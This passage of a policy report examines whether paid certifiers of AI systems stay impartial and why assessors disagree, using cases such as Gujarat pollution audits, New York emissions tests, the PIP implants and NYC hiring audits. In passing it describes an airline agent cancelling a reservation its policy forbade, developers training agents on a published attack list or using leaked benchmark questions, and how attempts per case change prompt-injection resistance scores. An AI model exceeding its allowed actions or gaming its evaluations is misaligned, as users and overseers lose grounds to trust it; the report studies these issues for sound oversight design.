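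Few certifiers would deliberately calculate this trade-off. An auditor is more likely to give a good client the benefit of the doubt on one borderline point, and later on another. Research by Max Bazerman and colleagues suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Even if no one at a certifier considers the trade-off, certifiers that please their clients keep them and grow.

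### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit each year. An audit firm visits the plant three times, measures its emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

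But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. The plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for a new system with four parts:

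- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

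Audits under the old rules were nearly useless. For particulates, one of the main air pollutants, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while the repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that would show compliance without looking suspicious.

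Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particulates, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

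The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules contribute a good deal to it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

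The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts need one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient to win business, which works against the pressure from repeat readings.

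The regulator's power to punish probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports would have given the plants much less reason to clean up if they could not have led to penalties.

### Competition among car testers

In New York State, where private garages test vehicle emissions, competition seems to have made certifiers more lenient rather than driving out the bad ones. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities and found that those with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Leniency rose with each additional competitor, up to the sixth.

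The details fit the leniency calculation. Garages with more competitors were more likely to lose customers after failing their cars. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. New garages, which had few customers to lose, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition.

A district with many garages might also have cleaner cars. To account for this, Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing method. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could rig by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars took a test that reads faults from the car's computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain by cleaner cars alone.

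Many states fix the price of an emissions test, so garages can't compete by discounting it. They can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail, and those customers may return for years of repairs. A flat fee therefore gives little protection if the client still chooses the assessor.

The rigged tailpipe test is probably the better comparison for AI. A certifier has a lot of room to be generous when it decides whether a developer's risk process is "appropriate", and less when it reports the result of a fixed test on a fixed version of a model.

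Studies of supply chains have found a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of whether supplier factories met codes of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods did. They also reported fewer if one of them had audited the factory before, or if the team had less training. Nobody repeated these inspections, so the study can't show how many violations the auditors missed. Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ from the rest.

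### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its certifier that it filled its breast implants with medical-grade silicone, but for years it used a cheaper industrial gel in most of them. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

Under EU law, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that a government has authorised to assess products. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. The law required TÜV Rheinland to examine the implants' design, approve PIP's quality system and inspect the factory periodically to check that PIP followed the system. The law also allowed the certifier to make unannounced visits and have products tested.

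TÜV Rheinland announced each of its eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel beforehand. The certifier never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested in that time. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that it would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices.

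The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Schmitt's case in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court said that the certifier's work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to some of the women.

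PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and none of this shows that the certifier knew about the gel and kept quiet to protect its fees. But a certifier that depends on its client has little reason to do expensive and unwelcome checks that the rules leave optional. The threat of liability was also remote, since the Paris judgment came 11 years after the discovery.

The EU has since made some of the optional checks compulsory. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples. These visits resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that the same certifier makes them and the manufacturer still pays it.

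### Can reputation keep certifiers honest?

Defenders of client payment reply that a certifier's business depends entirely on its credibility. If buyers learn that it certifies anyone who pays, its certificates become worthless and all its clients leave, so a sensible certifier with a hundred clients would not risk losing the other 99 to please one.

The argument is sound within its limits. It fits the collapse of the web certificate authority DigiNotar, because browser makers could tell who was to blame.

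But concern for its reputation didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving misleading accounts for the energy company Enron, and the firm collapsed in 2002, after Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue of some $9 billion, so it could have afforded to lose the client. The partners who dealt with Enron, however, depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the report personally may reduce this problem, and some evidence from financial auditing suggests that it improves the work.

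In Gujarat, a reputation for strictness would have lost an auditor business. The plants chose the auditors and wanted clean reports, and the regulator hardly looked at the reports because it didn't believe them. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. One study compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Another study found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

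Reputation works best at keeping certifiers honest when failures come to light quickly, people can trace them to a particular certifier, and whoever chooses the certifier wants it to be strict. Parts of AI certification meet these conditions. A bank whose certified AI customer-service agent keeps giving wrong answers will notice within months, and if the bank was the one that asked for the certificate, it can stop accepting that certifier's certificates.

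The conditions don't hold for rare, severe harms. A certifier could wrongly approve a developer's safeguards against biological misuse for ten years without anyone finding out. Some buyers may also want a certificate only to satisfy their own procurement rules, so the cheapest and easiest one will do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

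### Independence rules for AI evaluators

Most outside assessment of the leading AI companies is still evaluation of particular models rather than certification, and philanthropy pays for some of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something more ambitious, in which auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security practices as a whole. They recommend these rules to keep the auditors independent:

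- An audit firm should not depend on any single client for a material share of its revenue. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees.
- A firm should keep its audits strictly apart from other services, such as consulting.
- Lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.
- People who move between an audit firm and an AI company, in either direction, should wait for a cooling-off period.
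- A public register should list auditors' affiliations and financial interests.
- Payment should not depend on the findings, and standard contract terms should make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

The revenue limit directly reduces the incentive to be lenient, because it keeps any one client's fees small compared with what the firm would lose in a scandal. But it is hard to apply in such a small market. An audit firm that charges every client the same fee needs at least seven clients to keep each one under 15% of revenue, and ten to keep each within 10%. There are few frontier developers, and they won't all choose the same firm. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and note that auditors could also take on other kinds of client.

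Cooling-off periods are hard to apply because there are too few qualified people. The same paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many experts in the field hold shares in AI companies. The paper suggests that recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the lead auditor understands the work well enough to disagree with them.

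AEF-1 is the first standard to put such rules into practice. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI (where Miles Brundage works) and other evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, so the evaluators are writing the rules for their own independence. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results.

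*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in these rules. The employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns them, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. An evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In one hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator four times their salary, plus shares, during the evaluation.

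The most serious of these gaps concerns job offers, because an offer could be worth more to the evaluator than any fee is to the organisation. A cooling-off period would close much of this gap. Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", since loopholes alone don't show that anybody softened a finding.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak remedy on its own. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A bank reading an AI audit could easily make the same mistake, even if the auditor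 disclosed that the audited company had paid for it.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. It says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree. This could make leniency riskier for an evaluator, because readers could compare its report with a harsher one.

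Evaluators who work inside a company for months will get to know its staff, and many will like them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity bias and capture. The supply-chain study supports rotating individuals, since auditors who returned to a factory reported fewer violations. Rotating firms may achieve less if the client picks each replacement, as in Gujarat, where a three-year limit did not stop plants from finding another lenient auditor.

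The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the riskiest models to use independent external evaluators if they can find qualified ones. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still seeking experts to advise on what independence should mean, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The office has since published a report on the resulting workshop.

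### Access as a second kind of payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. Developers mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get to test the next model. Losing access could ruin a non-profit whose donors support it because it tests the latest systems.

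The leniency calculation should count lost access as a cost of honesty, along with lost fees. Suppose a foundation pays all of an evaluator's costs and the developer pays nothing. If a harsh report carries a 20% chance of losing access, and the foundation would then withdraw a $2 million grant, honesty still costs the evaluator $400,000 on average, more than in the first example.

Brundage and colleagues describe this implicit pressure to avoid damaging findings and note that mandatory audits, standard terms and government oversight partly relieve it in other fields. A right of access that the developer can't withdraw would help a donor-funded evaluator more than any rule about fees. As Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 can't provide that right because a voluntary standard for evaluators does not bind the companies that hold the models.

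### Taking the choice away from the client

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system in which AI companies would not choose or directly pay their auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee auditors. AI companies that opted in would pay the clearinghouse a fee, which it would use to support the auditors, and it would decide who audits whom. The companies would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward or punish a particular auditor.

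In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh slightly overstate the problem when they say AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations and on vendors the companies select. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test leading models, though they too mostly rely on companies to grant access voluntarily.

Other proposals change only who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money in a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the first contributors together. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting and distributing such money as separate problems. This is sensible because a pooled fund would change little if each company could still choose its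 evaluator, as drivers in New York can choose a garage.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulators, insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They consider insurers well suited to the role because insurers want accurate estimates of risk, an argument close to the one AIUC's founders make for AIUC-1. But Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is so little evidence on any of them.

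The AI proposals copy the Gujarat design unevenly:

| Part of the Gujarat design | Closest proposal for AI | What nobody has tested in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to assign them neutrally | Whether there are enough qualified auditors to choose from |
| Flat fee from a central fund | An industry fee or a common fund | Whether contributors would gain influence over the fund |
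| Unannounced repeat readings | Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to examine the quality of audits | Whether a second team would reach the same result |
| Pay for accuracy | None of these proposals | What to measure accuracy against |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of firms could do roughly the same job. AI evaluators specialise in different risks; SecureBio, for instance, assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research concentrates on deception. If only one organisation can test for a particular danger, a clearinghouse has nobody else to assign, and the developer knows in advance who will assess it. Random assignment would work better for routine audits of documents and security controls, which many accounting firms can do.

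The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the clearinghouse plan. Suppose six developers each pay $5 million a year. If one of them receives a harsh report and leaves, no single auditor loses a client, but the clearinghouse loses a sixth of its income. The pressure to be lenient would then move from the auditors to the body that chooses them. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory, or reduce it by tying membership to a valuable benefit, such as access to government contracts.

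A central payer also has to pay enough to cover the work. In Gujarat the old price did not, so the flat fee was nearly double what plants had been paying. Buyers of AI certificates can also treat a low price as a warning sign, because a certifier that charges less than its tests would cost to run probably isn't running all of them.

Repeat checks would deter auditors less in a small market. If an auditor falsifies its results for ten clients and an inspector independently re-checks each client with a probability of 20%, the inspector has an 89% chance of re-checking at least one of them. With three clients the chance is 49%, so a scheme for frontier developers would have to re-check a larger share of audits to deter falsification as strongly.

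The re-checkers would also need the same model version and the same access as the first team. Even then, two competent teams could disagree in good faith, usually by more than engineers measuring smoke from a chimney would. Until evaluators know how much honest results vary, paying for accuracy could reward those who guess what the second team will report.

One way around this is to test auditors on a flaw that is already known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A clearinghouse could ask a developer to build a test model with a known flaw, such as a hidden way around its safeguards, and give it to several auditors among their ordinary work. An auditor that missed the flaw might be careless rather than lenient, but buyers would want to know in either case.

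## Why do certifiers read the same requirement differently?

Even a certifier that gains nothing by being lenient can reach a different verdict from an equally honest competitor. Suppose a standard requires an AI agent to resist malicious instructions in at least 95% of test cases. This is much more precise than most AI requirements, but two certifiers could still apply it differently:

| Source of disagreement | How two certifiers could differ |
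|---|---|
| Vague words | One counts any refusal as resistance, and the other also expects the agent to finish the user's legitimate task |
| Scope | One tests the agent alone, and the other includes the email and payment tools connected to it |
| Sampling | One happens to draw harder test cases |
| Test method | One lets the attacker try once per case, and the other allows ten tries |
| Pass threshold | One applies the 95% to all cases together, and the other to each type of attack |
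| Assessor skill | One runs a list of known attacks, and the other employs people who can invent new ones |
| Later changes | The developer replaces the underlying model between the two audits |

### One agent, two verdicts

Two certifiers can both follow the text of a requirement and reach opposite results because they allow different numbers of attempts per test case. Suppose that in every case an attack succeeds 1% of the time per attempt. A certifier that allows one attempt per case will record about 99% resistance and pass the agent. Another allows ten independent attempts and counts a case as resisted only if all ten fail. The chance of that is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the agent fails.

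If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker gets *k* independent attempts, the expected resistance is (1 − *p*)^*k*. This agent would narrowly pass with five attempts, at 95.1%, and narrowly fail with six, at 94.1%.

The right number of attempts per test case depends on how people will use the agent. If strangers can email it, an attacker can try a hundred times, and an attack that works 1% of the time then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A single attempt per case would then be a poor test, even though the standard allows it.

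A buyer can't simply convert one certifier's result into the other's. A second agent could fall for the attack every time in one case out of a hundred and never in the rest. It would also score 99% with one attempt, but it would still score 99% with ten, so only repeated attempts can distinguish the two agents.

Certifiers can also reach different results because they happen to test different cases. Suppose an agent's true resistance is 93%, so it ought to fail, and two certifiers each draw 100 cases at random. Each has about a 29% chance of passing the agent, and they have about a 41% chance of disagreeing. With 1,000 cases each, a certifier's chance of wrongly passing the agent falls below 1%.

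Certifiers also have to decide what to count. If the test software crashes in 10 of 100 cases and the attack succeeds in 5 of the other 90, the agent scores 95% when the certifier counts crashes as resistance, 94.4% when it leaves them out, and 85% when it counts them as failures.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents in which public institutes from several countries had to decide when a refusal should count as a pass. When a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only if it refused to do any part of the task. When the request was harmless but a file contained a malicious instruction, the agent failed if it refused the request. A certifier who treated every refusal as safe would have given some of these agents higher marks.

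An added sentence in the standard can specify the number of attempts. Terms like "appropriate" and "adequate" are harder to define precisely, because two auditors may understand the word and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the experience an auditor must have, but experience alone doesn't settle that disagreement.

The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty with explainability, meaning that people can understand how a system reached its result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that the Act gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it. One certifier might accept a written list of the factors behind a decision, while another might want a tool that traces each decision. Verma and colleagues also see an advantage in this gap, since it leaves people free to try different methods.

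### How often do assessors disagree?

The closest evidence on certifiers comes from studies in which several people or AI systems judged the same material. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the controls and differed by more than one level on only one control. Even a one-level difference changes the verdict if the pass mark lies between the two scores.

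The assessors disagreed mostly when a document described a control but they had no separate evidence to inspect. For example, a project's documentation might mention scanning for vulnerabilities without showing that a failed scan stops the release. Management system audits rely heavily on documents, so this problem is likely to be common in them.

Experts can disagree even when they apply the same guidelines. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations to decide which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

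Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges because people can't read thousands of transcripts. These judges differ in strictness as well. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gave three models the same 300 solutions to science problems and asked them to flag those that reached the answer by a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. If a standard allowed shortcuts in up to 30% of solutions, this set would pass with Claude or Gemini as the judge and fail with GPT-5.2.

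A judge can also be very consistent and still misjudge whether an agent completed its task correctly. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations with airline and retail agents. An AI judge that read the same conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed in only 56.2% of conversations with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one.

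In one case, an agent cancelled a customer's reservation even though the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A stronger model used as the judge still passed 6. When Im gave the stronger model the airline's policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

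A simple rule caught all 11 without using an AI model. It compared whether the agent should have changed the database with whether it did. Operators of live services seldom know the right answer in advance, but a certifier that designs its own test cases does. The certifier could detect this kind of failure by checking what the agent did, without needing a judge's opinion of the conversation.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases and another in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators. The true gap may be larger, because the annotators could see the judges' verdicts while making their own.

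### Six raters and 924 companies

The clearest illustration of why assessors disagree comes from the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use to compare companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

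To find the causes, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, averaged each agency's indicators within each category, and estimated how much weight the agency gave it. This let them split the disagreement into three parts:

- Differences in measurement accounted for 56%. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits.
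- Differences in scope accounted for 38%. One agency might consider lobbying while another ignored it.
- Differences in weight accounted for only 6%.

More than half of the disagreement would therefore remain even if all six agencies agreed on what to cover and how much each topic should count. Certifiers who share a standard should differ less in scope than ESG agencies, which each use their own method. But if the standard specifies only what to assess and not how to assess it, the largest source of disagreement remains.

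Leniency towards paying clients doesn't explain these results, because investors, not the rated companies, pay for ESG ratings. Credit rating agencies take money from the companies they rate, yet they agree almost perfectly, partly because they all try to predict the same event, a failure to repay. AI safety assessors have no single event to predict, so in this respect they are more like ESG raters. Close agreement doesn't prove accuracy, as the inflated credit ratings before 2008 showed.

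Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI auditor who is impressed by a developer's security team might likewise judge its risk assessment more leniently. A certifier could reduce the effect by having different people assess each area before they see one another's conclusions.

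### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit each year for certain automated hiring and promotion tools. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each racial and sex group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

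Employers have a good deal of discretion in deciding whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers their software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software or decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and an outsider can't tell which. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology cited the law as one that seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

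City rules also largely let the auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Auditors applied even the formula differently. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. No impact ratio should exceed 1, because the auditor divides by the highest share. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest share.

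In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A, 40 of 100 from group B and 3 of 4 from group C. Group C makes up less than 2% of the applicants, and the law allows auditors to leave out ratios for groups that small. An auditor who ignores group C entirely divides group B's 40% by group A's 50% and gets a ratio of 0.8, which just avoids the warning level. An auditor who divides by group C's 75%, the highest rate, gets 0.53.

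The auditors' choice of data made some results nearly meaningless. The law permits test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to the group in question. If they resembled the applicants who did state their race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

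### Who decides what a requirement means?

The certifier is the first to interpret a requirement, usually in private and for one client. If someone asks the standard's owner for a ruling, the answer can affect every certifier and product. The people who write that answer can change how a rule works in practice without the consultation and votes that new wording would need.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982) describes how two committee officers abused this power. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had a boiler code, adopted by 46 states, which required each boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to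 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, whose device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel to prevent needless shutdowns when the water surged or bubbled.

According to Hoke (2011), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers, John James was both a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller and vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and the group planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

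ASME passed the letter to Hardin without knowing that he had helped write it. As chairman, he could reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as the reply was "unofficial". He wrote that a device with a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead with a staff member's signature, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to suggest that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

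Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later and demanded a correction. ASME then explained that a delay was acceptable if the device still cut off the fuel before the water reached the lowest part of the gauge. But many customers still avoided the product, and Hydrolevel filed for bankruptcy before its lawsuit came to trial. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, a boiler insurer, settled for $75,000.

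ASME refused to settle and argued that it should not have to answer for volunteers acting without its permission. The Supreme Court disagreed, because ASME had given the two men the appearance of speaking for it. The Court reasoned that a standards body can best prevent such abuse, and that a body liable only for conduct it had approved would have a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing.

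Something similar could happen with AI agents. Suppose a standard requires an agent to "block" malicious instructions, and a new company's product pauses suspicious actions until a person approves them. A committee officer who works for a competitor could write that pausing is not blocking. The officer might be sincere, but customers would have no way to know.

Hoke reports that ASME and other standards bodies later changed their procedures to require consensus on interpretations as well as on standards. A good procedure would also require anyone who helped draft a question to disclose that and take no part in answering it. AIUC both owns the AIUC-1 standard and issues the certificates, so such rules would need to cover its commercial staff.

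### Which remedies would help?

Publishing interpretations takes little effort and would have helped Hydrolevel, which could have objected before the letter spread among its customers. It also lets rival certifiers apply the same ruling. For the 95% requirement, a published answer setting the number of attempts at ten would end that disagreement. But someone has to notice that a requirement is unclear and ask about it, and a certifier that has always allowed one attempt may never suspect that others allow ten.

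Shared test suites go further by giving every certifier the same cases and scoring rules, but they work only if certifiers also run the tests in the same way. American, British and Singaporean government institutes found this in late 2024 when they tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that their results differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore recorded 89.9%, while the final American figure was 96.4%.

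The institutes shared their code and records and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the model's answers and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2% and Britain's was 94.8%. If a standard had set a pass mark of 95%, the corrections would have changed Singapore's verdict from fail to pass, but the model would still have failed in Britain.

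The institutes' second test, on reading comprehension, produced scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. This time the scores differed mainly because the Americans had chosen to put more effort into instructions that brought out the model's best performance. Debugging can't determine how hard a tester should try, so a security standard has to specify how much time, skill and information the imagined attacker has.

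Certifiers could hold similar calibration exercises, in which several of them assess the same agent separately and then compare their verdicts on each requirement. They should not see one another's results on the first pass. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends this for clinicians checking an AI judge, along with deciding in advance how to resolve disagreements.

The organisers should not rely on a single agreement rate. In the same paper's illustration, a judge and a group of clinicians agree on 90% of medical notes. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe notes when they are common, but can miss all of them when they are rare and still have the same agreement rate. An exercise for certifiers should therefore include enough agents with serious flaws to show which certifiers find them.

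This would probably be the most informative remedy, but also an expensive one. The three institutes' technical experts met every week to coordinate tests of a single model. Commercial certifiers have little reason to take part voluntarily, since they might learn that their own work is the outlier. A scheme owner or accreditation body could make participation a condition of approval and charge each certifier a share of the cost.

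Witnessed audits, which AIUC already requires before it fully approves an auditor, can expose auditors who skip steps or don't understand the technology. They are less useful for finding different interpretations of a requirement, because the witness sees only one team's interpretation and the team knows it is being watched. The witness also needs a clear idea of what the auditor should be able to do. In aviation, third-party auditors must complete specified training. But more than half of the AI audit documents in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, don't specify an auditor's role.

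Certifiers could also publish the reasons for their decisions, including the number of cases and attempts, how they treated crashes and which version they tested. A buyer could then see that one agent's 99% and another's 90% came from different tests. Gerchick and colleagues found the impossible ratios in New York only because the law made employers publish their results. Even so, they spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits, and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers recommend a central public repository, a standard format and a duty to keep earlier audits available. For security tests, certifiers would have to withhold the attacks, but they could publish the method and the counts.

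### The cost of a precise test

The more exactly a standard specifies a test, the easier it is for a developer to prepare for that test alone. Suppose a standard lists 500 attacks and a developer trains its agent to resist each of them. Every certifier will record a score of 100%, even if a slightly different attack works half the time. Buyers will then learn very little from the certificate, even though the certifiers agree.

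Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research on better ones.

A precise test also goes out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and began handling images. An audit standard written for the original product would not have covered the new features. They also warn that test material can leak to developers. For instance, OpenAI had access to many questions and answers from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, before that access became public. Even if a developer doesn't train on leaked questions, it can use them to choose which version of a model to release.

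Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent audit standards board to keep audit methods current and examine both the finished systems and how developers build them. A board could respond to a new type of attack sooner than a committee that revises its standard every five years. But it would hold the same power that James and Hardin misused, so it would need to publish its rulings and exclude members who have a stake in the outcome.

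A scheme owner can avoid part of the trade-off by publishing a fixed number of attempts, fixed scoring rules and a fixed pass mark, while keeping the attacks secret and replacing them regularly. New attacks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so certificates from different years might not be comparable. To check, the owner could run the old and new sets on the same unchanged agent and adjust the mix of attacks if the scores differ.

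## What happens when several standards compete?

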